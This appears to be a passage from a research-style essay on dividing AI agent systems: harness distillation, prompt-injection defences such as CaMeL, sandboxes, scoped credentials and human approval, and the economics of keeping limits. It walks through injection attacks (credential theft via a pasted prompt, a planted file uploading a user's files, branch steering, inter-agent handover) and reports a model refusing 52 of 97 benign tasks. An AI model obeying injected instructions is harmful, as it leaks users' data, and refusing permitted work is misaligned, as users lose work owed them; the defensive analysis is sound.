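The theorem defines a short chain of reasoning as one that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the map. A map with 1,000 junctions takes a million bits to write down as a full table, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The student may write some fixed multiple of 20 tokens, while the harness may make up to a million queries. Current reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens, and the theorem doesn't rule out that one of them could carry out the whole search in a single long chain, without dividing the work. The theorem separates short computations from long ones, and a harness is only one way to make a computation longer.

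The experiments support this. On small puzzles, a student the same size as the model in the harness never caught up with the harness, however the researchers varied the amount and mix of training data. Larger students caught up and eventually overtook it. In a 20-step arithmetic task, a model trained to write out only the first few steps did far worse than the same model in a harness, but it matched the harness when its training covered 19 or 20 steps.

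Gai and colleagues then tried competition mathematics with a Qwen model that has 1.7 billion weights. In the largest version of the harness, the model writes 64 separate solutions. Another 16 calls each combine four of these into a new solution, four more calls combine those 16, and a last call writes the answer. With these 85 calls per problem, the system solved 43.6% of the problems, and the model alone solved about 31%. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, so training preserved about two-fifths of the gain. Giving the training method more adjustable weights added only 2.2 points, but a student with four billion weights reached the system's score.

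The larger student presumably knew more mathematics to begin with, so its success doesn't prove that it absorbed the harness. The distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants the answers, but it matters for predicting whether harnesses will disappear, because someone could put the larger model in a harness too. Gai and colleagues tried something similar with QED-Nano, a model of the same size trained intensively to write proofs. Harnesses of up to seven calls gave it no clear gain, so the stronger model had made them redundant, but a harness with 40 calls did help. That harness was also harder to replace through training, because the transcript of its 40 calls would have been more than five times as long as the context window the researchers considered for training a student.

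### Models that learn to delegate

Training can also teach a model to divide its work well rather than do without division. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design in which the harness stores a long text in a programming environment instead of putting it all into the model's context. The model writes code to search the text and cut out passages, and it can call itself on any passage and use the reply. It could thus find which of 5,000 customer complaints mention a refund without ever having all 5,000 in its context at once.

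The contexts are separate, but the developer hasn't specified where to cut the text or how many calls to make. Zhang and colleagues report good results on inputs up to a hundred times longer than the model's context window. They also trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights to work this way, and it outperformed the original model by 28.3% on average. Tran and Kiela's information argument has little force here because no single call can hold the whole input.

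Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 (2026) to direct an "agent swarm". The main agent can create up to 100 sub-agents, give each a part of the task and collect the results, without any roles or workflow written in advance. Moonshot trained the main agent with reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed. Early in training, it also rewarded the model for working in parallel, because a model that starts out doing everything itself may never learn that delegating helps. It later shifted the reward towards success at the task.

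Moonshot says the swarm can finish a task up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Comparisons that match only tokens don't measure this speedup. Suppose one agent needs an hour to check 50 suppliers, while ten agents need ten minutes but use 50% more tokens. The ten agents might well do worse on a token-matched test, but a buyer waiting for the list may gladly pay more to get it sooner.

Yudkowsky objected that designers of multi-agent systems hard-code what training could do better. His objection applies only partly to these systems. People still chose to have a main agent and sub-agents, and Moonshot's early reward for parallel work reflects a belief about how to solve problems. But the model learned when and what to delegate. If this approach keeps improving, the bitter lesson could lead to systems that have more divisions than today's but fewer designed by people.

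### What a developer can conclude

For tasks that fit comfortably into one context, a single capable model is now a sensible starting point, and a developer who adds agents should have to show that they beat repeated sampling at the same cost. On long tasks, resets, records and the choice of what to show the model still improve results, although better models keep changing which of these are necessary. The refund shop could run 500 old emails through its two calls and through a single call with the same token budget, then have an employee grade the decisions blind. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

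If the single call won, the shop would have no reason to separate reading from deciding to get better decisions, but it might still do so to keep a customer's words away from the call that can pay. None of these experiments measures that benefit or tests permissions. Tran and Kiela explicitly leave safety constraints out of their comparison. Rodionov used only the prompt to forbid his agent to reset the game, so the agent could still have sent the command. He did run his agents in sealed containers with restricted network access, but he applied the same restrictions to every version, so his scores can't show how much they reduced performance.

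## What permissions and bounds provide, and what they cost

The refund shop keeps a customer's words away from the call that can issue refunds because they might contain a prompt injection. This is text that gets a model to follow instructions its user never intended. An injection is direct if it arrives as the user's own request, and indirect if an attacker hides it in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Strangers can write much of what an agent reads, so indirect attacks threaten almost any agent that also has access to something valuable.

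A developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, or limit what it can do if it follows them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that an agent can't leak a password that never enters its environment, whether the cause would have been an attacker, a careless user or the model's own mistake. Such a limit applies to every output, so nobody has to recognise the bad ones.

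Models can now be trained to resist attacks very well. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark. But the figure rose to 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, and an attacker can easily send 100 emails.

Training is also a weak defence when harmful instructions come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Its defences depend heavily on what the user wants, and the user had apparently asked for this. A block on unapproved network addresses would have stopped the theft even when Claude complied.

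### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design for agents that read untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes CaMeL as a concrete version of the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to separate the model that reads untrusted text from the model that can act. Twin Agent also separates the two.

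Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Priya a summary of the latest meeting notes.

1. A planning call sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning call.
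3. A reading call, which has no tools, receives the notes and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from, so it knows that the summary came from the notes. Before sending the email, it checks the action against the owner's policies. One policy might be that the contents of a private file can only go to people with access to that file.

Suppose someone has added a line to the notes that tells the assistant to send the company's passwords to an outside address. The planning call doesn't receive this line. The reading call does, and may follow it, but it can only return text. The program has no step that opens the password file or writes to a second address. Untrusted text therefore can't add actions to the plan, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity.

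This doesn't stop every attack. If the user had asked the assistant to email everyone named in the notes, the program would have to take the addresses from the notes, and an attacker could add one. The assistant would follow its plan exactly and still send the summary to the attacker. The policy check in step 4 is meant for such cases. Neither protection guarantees that the summary is true, so an attacker could still make the reading call produce a summary that gives Priya the wrong deadline.

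CaMeL limits authority partly by dividing work between planning and reading calls that see different information. A model writes the steps instead of the developer, but they are still fixed before any call reads the notes. Some of CaMeL's drawbacks therefore come from planning without knowing what the notes say.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on two benchmarks with five models, in systems where a main agent passes work to specialised sub-agents. AssetOpsBench has questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. MultiAgentDojo has office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking it.

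| Model | Equipment tasks, without CaMeL | Equipment tasks, with CaMeL | Office and other tasks, without CaMeL | Office and other tasks, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

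Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, possibly because they looked like a security test, so its figures in the last two columns cover only the other 45. The researchers switched off the policy checks, so these losses come from planning blind, and strict policies could add to them.

In return, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, initially the most vulnerable model, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%.

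Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add the step at that point, but a CaMeL agent has to follow the program it has written. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the main program continued without detecting the mismatch.

The few successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. In one task, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, one of which contained hidden instructions. The main agent pasted the website's text into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning call treated the whole request as trusted and sent a malicious link to a third person. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the handover allowed untrusted text to be treated as an instruction. Dividing a system into more agents can therefore create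 a weakness that a single CaMeL agent doesn't have.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for data, which the receiving agent's planning call can't read. No attack succeeded after that. The fix lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average on the equipment tasks, and by as much as 15.5 points on the other tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop.

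CaMeL also uses more computation. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original paper's results as a loss of several points in task success and 2.8 times as many tokens. Developers of rival defences have measured larger increases. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 mostly small open-weight models and found that it used 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL raised the average time per task from 11 to 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. These figures may be somewhat pessimistic, because rivals have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, but even a much smaller delay would annoy someone waiting for a short email.

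### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally checks the screen before each action, but CaMeL's planning call has no access to the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for what might appear. At each step, a separate model checks the screen for something specific, such as a cookie banner, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

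These programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's usual programs, which handle tasks with ordinary tools such as email and calendars.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.88 times the tokens. The 57% figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and with one attempt it falls to 28.4%. In practice, someone would have to recognise the successful attempt, and the failed ones might already have sent an email or deleted a file.

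An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. Many plans include a step that closes any cookie banner, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as one, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker influences which of the planned actions the agent takes without adding a new one. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but neither reliably stopped the attacks.

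### Cheaper limits

Most developers use simpler limits that don't require a special planner.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files, programs and network addresses outside a set area | Damage inside the area, and leaks through any address it allows |
| Scoped credential, a key that works only for certain data or actions | Use of other accounts and data | Misuse of whatever the key opens |
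| Spending cap | Large payments and runaway bills | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting a file |
| Time or step limit | Endless loops and long unsupervised runs | Harm that happens quickly |
| Human approval | Actions that the approver recognises as harmful | Actions that look harmless, or that a tired approver lets through |

A sandbox can reduce interruptions as well as damage. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file edit, command and network connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Approval requests fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made fairly safe.

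But Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak what the agent can read, and that an agent can damage any project folder it can write to. Anthropic's Cowork product had this leak problem because its sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers for the product to work. An outside researcher planted a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the sandbox allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

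Davidovich and colleagues measured the effect of such restrictions by running 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then with no administrator rights, a short list of permitted network addresses, and a mostly read-only file system. Under the restrictions, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Every agent also cost more to run, by 16% to 167%.

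Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell 18 points, while its cost rose only 16%. For these two agents, there are also results for an intermediate level that removes only administrator rights, and this accounted for most of the drop in both. Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% without administrator rights, and to 53.9% when network and file restrictions were added. Grok's fell from 82.0% to 73.0% without administrator rights and was 74.9% under the full restrictions.

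The restrictions probably reduce performance less in ordinary use than these figures suggest. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so the agents had to discover each one by hitting an error. The automatic grading also rejected some valid solutions that took an unusual approach. On one task, no attempt passed under the original grading, but 81% passed after a correction.

**Scoped credentials.** Anthropic fixed the leak in Cowork by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token, which blocks requests made with an attacker's key. The user's main credentials stay outside the sandbox, and an administrator can cancel the session's token without affecting the main credentials. Anthropic also notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Anthropic doesn't report any effect on task success. Any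 reduction presumably depends on how often the agent needs access that its credentials don't grant.

**Caps on money and time.** None of these studies tests a spending cap by itself, but the other restrictions affect what a sensible cap would be. The cost of running Grok on the 89 tasks rose from $46 to $123 under Davidovich and colleagues' restrictions. A company that had capped spending at twice the normal cost would have reached the cap before the agent finished.

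A limit on steps can prevent an agent from finishing many of its tasks. Foerster and colleagues' undefended Claude agent solved 37.7% of its tasks with a limit of 15 steps, while the published result with 50 steps is 58.1%. They attribute the gap to the lower limit, although they didn't run the 50-step version themselves. CaMeL itself lowers some models' scores by as much, about 20 points. But a developer can easily raise a step limit, and a better model may finish in fewer steps.

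Human approval works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project and approved or rejected the agent's commands. When the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

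An automated check, which uses a model to judge each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked only 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make the check the default, and testers may care less about a practice project than about their own code, but that doesn't easily explain the drop during a session. The check relies on a trained model that can make mistakes, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a sandbox does.

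People do better with fewer and larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the refund shop's arrangement, in which an employee sees only large refunds, uses attention better than asking about every step. It doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, since plans may be worse than commands.

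Approval also causes delay. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes, a user who has to approve every edit can't start a large task and walk away. Teams that adopted the automated check produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but they chose to adopt it, so other differences could explain some of the gain.

### Whether limits cost less as models improve

CaMeL mostly held back weaker models more than strong ones. The opposite result would have made the second claim much more plausible, because developers would have a growing reason to remove limits as models improved. On the office and other tasks, GPT-5.5 kept 85% of its successes under CaMeL and Fable 5 kept 93%, while the three weaker models kept only about half. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 is especially useful because GPT-5.5 is a later model from the same company, OpenAI. Under CaMeL, GPT-4.1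 lost 17 points on the equipment tasks and 40 on the others, while GPT-5.5 lost 5 and 13.

Fable 5 is the one clear exception. It was the best model on the equipment tasks without CaMeL, but with CaMeL it lost 21 points on them, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend isn't steady. With only 112 equipment tasks, the individual figures are also uncertain by several points.

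Tests on weaker models show large losses too. The 15 models Xu and colleagues tested completed 59.4% of their tasks without a defence and 24.9% with CaMeL. In *AgentSys* (2026), GPT-4o-mini completed only 30% under CaMeL, though no attack succeeded. Many small models can't write a working program. IBM's Granite 4.2, with eight billion weights, failed to produce one in 68% of attempts.

Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's ability and how often its programs failed. But 13 of their 15 models had 12 billion weights or fewer, and they switched off extended reasoning, which would probably have helped the models plan. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. Foerster and colleagues also found that results depended mainly on the planning model, and they expect better reasoning to reduce the drawbacks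 further.

Coding agents under ordinary restrictions don't show such a clear pattern. Davidovich and colleagues had only three attempts per task and warn against ranking the agents by how much performance they lose. That loss may never reach zero, though, because seven of the study's 89 tasks require something the restrictions forbid. Even a perfect agent could complete only 92% of the tasks.

Suppose a limit makes a share *f* of tasks impossible and doesn't affect the rest. If the impossible tasks are of average difficulty, the limit lowers a model's completion rate *u* by *u* × *f*. When *f* is 8%, a model that would otherwise complete 30% of tasks loses 2.4 percentage points, while one that would complete all of them loses 8. Better models lose more points, even though every model loses the same proportion of its successes.

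The losses in the coding study seem to come partly from tasks that the restrictions made impossible and partly from tasks that were still possible. The seven impossible tasks can account for at most 7.9 points. Grok's loss of 7.1 points could come entirely from them, but Luna lost at least ten points on tasks that were still possible. A better agent could recover those ten points, but only the organisation can recover the points lost on the impossible tasks, by relaxing a restriction.

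The best current answer is that planning blind is much less of a handicap for the strongest models, but forbidding a necessary action is still a handicap. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from one study of five models. None of these studies tested several generations of a leading model under the same limits, which would be a much better test.

Limits may also help less as models improve. Without CaMeL, attacks on MultiAgentDojo succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time, and none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded against every leading model tested.

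Ability alone doesn't make a model resistant to attack. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with no safeguards, but 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. Among the smaller models Xu and colleagues studied, the larger ones in a family were easier to attack, probably because they were better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

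### Objections to limits

Limits are often too coarse. A user may want an assistant to do whatever their landlord asks in an email, but a planner that can't see the email can't plan for that. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most can't handle tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. CaMeL is typical. In *AutoDojo* (2026), it was the most effective defence overall but reduced task success the most on four of the five models.

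More precise limits can recover some of this. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent that works normally but opens a temporary branch to handle risky data, then returns to its earlier state with only a restricted result. In its developers' own tests, the agent completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and they observed no successful attack in 1,320 trials, though a new attack might succeed. For the landlord's email, it may be best to show the user the proposed actions and ask for approval, since no software can work out which of a stranger's requests the user would agree to.

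An agent can also do harm within its limits. A coding agent that can write to a project folder can ruin the project, and Xu and colleagues' defence doesn't control the wording of messages, so an agent could send a false message to the right person. A company therefore still needs a competent model, and backups for the damage it can still do.

Permitted actions can combine into something forbidden. An agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to post on a public website, but not to publish the list. Checking each action separately would miss this. CaMeL can catch it because its interpreter tracks where the text of the post came from, provided the owner has written a suitable policy.

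A human approver needs similar information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested how people judge such requests. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt and 24.2% with the paper's design, which gave them more information. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, since a plain chronological log with the same facts reduced approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the paper's design could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

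Badly configured limits may provide little protection. Anthropic found that 5% of active Claude Code users on the command line had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much. Developers make mistakes too. In three reported vulnerabilities, Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so an attacker's settings could run commands immediately. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that when a separate system handles approvals, the software that runs the workflow can't ensure that every route to an action requires approval.

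Having the agent's own model write its limits is risky. Progent, another defence, checks each action against a policy that the model writes for the task. Xu and colleagues found that these policies let some attacks through on 14 of 15 models, while blocking at least a quarter of the changes the agents tried to make. In *INFUSE* (2026), a version of Progent adapted to command-line agents reduced task success by 64–75% on three of four models without clearly reducing attacks, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

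Xu and colleagues instead use ordinary software to derive the policy from the tools' descriptions. The policy allows a payment or message only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded. The system used fewer tokens than an undefended agent but completed only 28.1% of tasks, less than half the undefended agent's rate.

Configuration errors are serious but easier to repair than a model's tendencies. After Anthropic found that Claude Code read settings too early, it could correct the timing for every user. Anthropic also reports that widely used sandboxing software held up well, and that most failures were in parts the company had built itself. This is a good reason to use standard components and to test them. Before every run, Davidovich and colleagues' software tries to break each restriction, and it does not start the agent if any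 attempt succeeds.

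## Which divisions competition puts under pressure

A business that limits an AI agent gets less work done, uses more tokens or waits longer on every task. The harm that the limit prevents may never happen, so a rival without the limit can look better run for years. Whether the business drops the limit depends on how large these drawbacks are, how much harm the limit prevents and who would pay for that harm.

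### The parts of competitive pressure

Competition affects a division through five things:

1. Task success. A divided system may complete fewer tasks than an undivided one, or more.
2. Running cost. Extra calls use tokens, and the business has to pay any employee who reviews the agent's work.
3. Delay. Customers may go elsewhere while the agent waits for a person or for another call.
4. Engineering effort. Somebody has to build the division and keep it working as models and tools change.
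5. Expected loss from failures. This is the chance of each kind of failure multiplied by what it would cost the business.

Developers prescribe steps mainly to improve task success, and they sometimes separate contexts only to get better answers. Once these divisions stop improving the results, a business that competes on quality and price has little reason to maintain them.

Permissions have to reduce expected losses by enough to justify the effort of setting them up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Human approval also has to prevent enough losses to justify the wages and waiting time it requires.

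### When a limit pays for itself

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's agent does tasks worth $5 each, and succeeds at 90% of them without permission limits and 86% with them. The limits then cost the firm $0.20 a task, or $20,000 over 100,000 tasks. Suppose they also prevent an average of nine serious failures, such as deleting a customer's records, over those 100,000 tasks. The limits save the firm money if each such failure costs it more than about $2,200.

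If the same protection also requires an employee earning $60 an hour to spend two minutes approving each task, it adds $2 to the cost of each task. The protection then saves money only if a failure costs at least about $24,400.

The general formula for the break-even cost of a failure, *L*, is:

L = (v × Δq + r + d + e/n) / (s × Δp)

Here *v* is the value of a task, Δq is the drop in the success rate, *r* is the extra running cost per task, and *d* is the cost of delay. The engineering cost *e* is spread over *n* tasks. The firm bears a share *s* of the loss, and Δp is the reduction in the chance of a failure.

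| Arrangement | Cost per task | Break-even cost of a failure, firm bears all of it | Break-even cost, firm bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | $0.20 | $2,200 | $22,000 |
| Permissions, and approval of every task | $2.20 | $24,400 | $244,000 |
| Permissions, and approval of one task in a hundred | $0.22 | $2,400 | $24,000 |

The last row assumes that software can pick out the tasks that need approval and that these include nearly all the dangerous ones. In that case approval adds only two cents a task. The refund shop does something similar by sending an employee only the large refunds. The firm in the example would be under strong pressure to stop requiring approval for every task, but under much less pressure to drop it for the riskiest ones.

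A firm may bear only a tenth of a loss because the rest falls on its customers or on strangers, or because it would go bankrupt before paying in full. The permissions still prevent the same harm, but the firm receives only a tenth of the benefit. If a failure would do $10,000 of damage in total, permissions alone are well worth having for society, but a firm that bears a tenth of the damage saves money by removing them.

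Engineering costs add more per task for small firms. If the permissions cost $20,000 to build, they add $0.20 per task for a firm that will run 100,000 tasks, which doubles the break-even point. For a firm that will run ten million, they add $0.002 per task.

Small firms also have trouble seeing the benefit. A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a year gives up $200 a year for its permissions and prevents one failure about every 11 years. If a failure costs $10,000, the permissions prevent an average of $900 in losses a year, well above the $200 they cost. But in any given year, a rival without them has a 91% chance of avoiding the failure and coming out $200 ahead. Competition can therefore reward the worse decision for a long time. A firm that runs ten million tasks a year would have about 900 extra failures a year without permissions and would easily notice them.

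Better models can lower or raise the break-even cost. A strong model may lose fewer tasks under a given limit, as most did under CaMeL, which lowers it. It may also cause fewer serious failures without any limit, which raises it. If the drop in success shrank from four points to one, and the permissions prevented only a tenth as many failures, the break-even cost would rise from $2,200 to about $5,600.

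### Gwern's case for agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to give AI systems more authority. A tool AI only produces information, and people decide whether to act on it. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent AI takes the actions itself.

Part of the argument concerns delay. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

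The same thing can happen in an office. If an agent needs 18 minutes for a task and an employee needs two minutes to approve the result, dropping the approval saves 10% of the time. If a newer agent does the work in two minutes, dropping the approval saves half. The employee is no slower, but the firm has much more to gain by removing the approval.

People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes how, when chess players first teamed up with programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Once reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, a business that removes them gains in task success as well as speed.

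Gwern adds that customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that AI laboratories today build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense.

The rest of Gwern's argument is about intelligence. A system that can choose its actions should reach better answers than one that can't, because it can also choose which data to study, how long to think and when to consult other software. This is a good argument against prescribed steps, and models that learn when to delegate seem to support it. But it has little bearing on permissions, because a system can choose which of 5,000 complaints to read first without having the authority to pay refunds.

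The point about delay also applies more to approval than to other limits. A computer can check a spending cap almost instantly, so the cap can stay in place after human approval is removed. In high-frequency trading, for example, programs act without waiting for anyone, but firms tightly restrict what they can do. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern takes this to show that profitable firms can't keep many people in the loop, even though having so few makes it hard to intervene when something goes wrong. The loss is also a reason to have automatic limits that work as fast as the program.

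Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, takes a position between Gwern's and Drexler's. He accepts that people are too slow to approve high-frequency trades, but suggests that developers could finish all the learning and make all the strategic decisions before the program starts trading. They could also train it to respond only to patterns in numbers. He expects these designs to earn about as much as a program with a broad goal of maximising long-term returns.

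McCluskey also imagines running a pizza company. He can make all the policy decisions until it has a few hundred employees, but with thousands he has to let them decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health. He would still strictly limit how much they could spend on long-term development. But he doubts that such restraint will last, because monitoring is costly and he sees chess as a warning that people can be useful partners for about a decade and then become a liability.

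Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". That seems right about the pressure to remove human approval. Whether it is also right about the pressure to loosen permissions depends on how much of the damage from a disaster the firm itself would have to pay for.

### Hanson's reply and what buyers demand

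Robin Hanson thinks that people who expect one large AI system to displace many small services are repeating an old mistake about companies. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he recalls that Marx and Engels expected one firm to dominate each industry, and these firms to merge into a few giants. Most scholars no longer expect this of unregulated firms. Economists have found that making something in-house tends to be better than buying it when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a good contract for it. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

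A restaurant, for instance, will usually plan its own menu but buy payroll from another company. The payroll company needs to know the staff's hours and be able to pay their wages, but it doesn't need the recipes or the supplier accounts. Buying the service also limits the payroll company's authority, because the restaurant has to decide what to hand over.

Hanson's critics think that merging services would make them so much more efficient that the make-or-buy evidence doesn't apply. He replies that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones will need more. He also notes that some of the forces making technology firms large, such as patent pools and the fixed cost of complying with regulation, have nothing to do with efficiency.

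This is a good reason to doubt that competition always favours mergers, but it is only an analogy. Hanson wrote in 2019, and language models have since made the underlying technology much more concentrated. A restaurant could buy payroll, bookings and accounting from three companies that all call the same model. Authority would still be divided among the three companies, even though they all relied on one set of weights. Hanson's evidence is most relevant to whether businesses will keep such boundaries between suppliers. It doesn't show whether a developer should keep a fixed plan inside one product.

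Buyers can also counteract the pressure by refusing to buy a system without limits. *The Bitter Lesson Stops at the Lab Door*, a practitioner's essay, accepts Sutton's lesson for AI research but argues that organisations need checks, typed interfaces and review before they can trust a model's output. It gives the example of Kiro, an AWS coding tool that news reports in February 2026 blamed for a 13-hour disruption to an AWS service. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls. Either explanation gives customers a reason to ask about access controls before buying.

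The essay also argues that reviewers' corrections can become training data, so the system improves on the cases it used to get wrong and needs less review later. In the invented example, the corrections would have to be worth about $2 per reviewed task to cover the employee's time. That is plausible for a new product in medicine or law, but much less so for routine refunds that the system has already handled many times.

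An insurer could strengthen or weaken a firm's reason to keep its permission limits. If the insurer pays for every failure and charges all its customers the same premium, the firm bears almost none of the loss and may as well drop the limits. If the insurer charges less to firms that have them, the firm benefits every month instead of once in 11 years. If a failure costs $10,000, the limits in the example save the insurer $0.90 a task, so it could offer a discount well above the $0.20 a task they cost.

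Regulators can require a limit, which removes the advantage of dropping it, at least among firms that obey. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Such a law can preserve human approval even where approval costs more than it saves, but it can't make reviewers pay attention.

### What deployed agents looked like in 2025

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) bases its main survey results on 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot phase.

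These systems were much more divided than the second claim implies they should be. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the order of work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looked up the coverage, reviewed the medical need and then identified risks, with some freedom within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with strict checks on the results.

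Survey respondents also reported how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% took at most ten steps and 47% took fewer than five. Because the sample is small, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

Delay mattered less than Gwern's trading example suggests. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams could let their agents work in the background. Some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The teams said an agent that takes several minutes is still about ten times faster than the people who used to do the work. Only five cases, including voice assistants, needed an immediate response.

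Running cost also mattered little. The teams mostly used the best commercial models they could get, since the price of tokens was negligible compared with the salaries of doctors or senior engineers. An extra model call is therefore easy to afford, but those salaries make human approval expensive.

Many teams also limited what their agents could do. One agent investigated faults and wrote reports but could not change the live system. Another had the same access rights as the employee using it. Pan and colleagues found that teams concentrated on quality and achieved security mostly as a by-product of such designs. About 38% of practitioners named technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, while 17% named compliance and 3% named governance.

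Most of these businesses seem to have divided their systems to make agents more reliable, with little prompting from regulators. Better models could therefore make the fixed workflows and short runs unnecessary. If an agent stops after five steps because it tends to go wrong on the sixth, developers will let a more reliable agent take more. Workflows also create engineering work, because a newer model can break one that depends on the old model's behavior. Some teams kept older models running for this reason, and a rival with a simpler system could switch sooner.

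Pan and colleagues think that human oversight may last as a deliberate design principle. Their data can't show whether it will, because they cover only part of one year and include only systems that reached deployment. Many participants also came from the researchers' own networks. But the study shows that dividing a system was no obstacle to selling or using it in 2025.

### How users change their supervision

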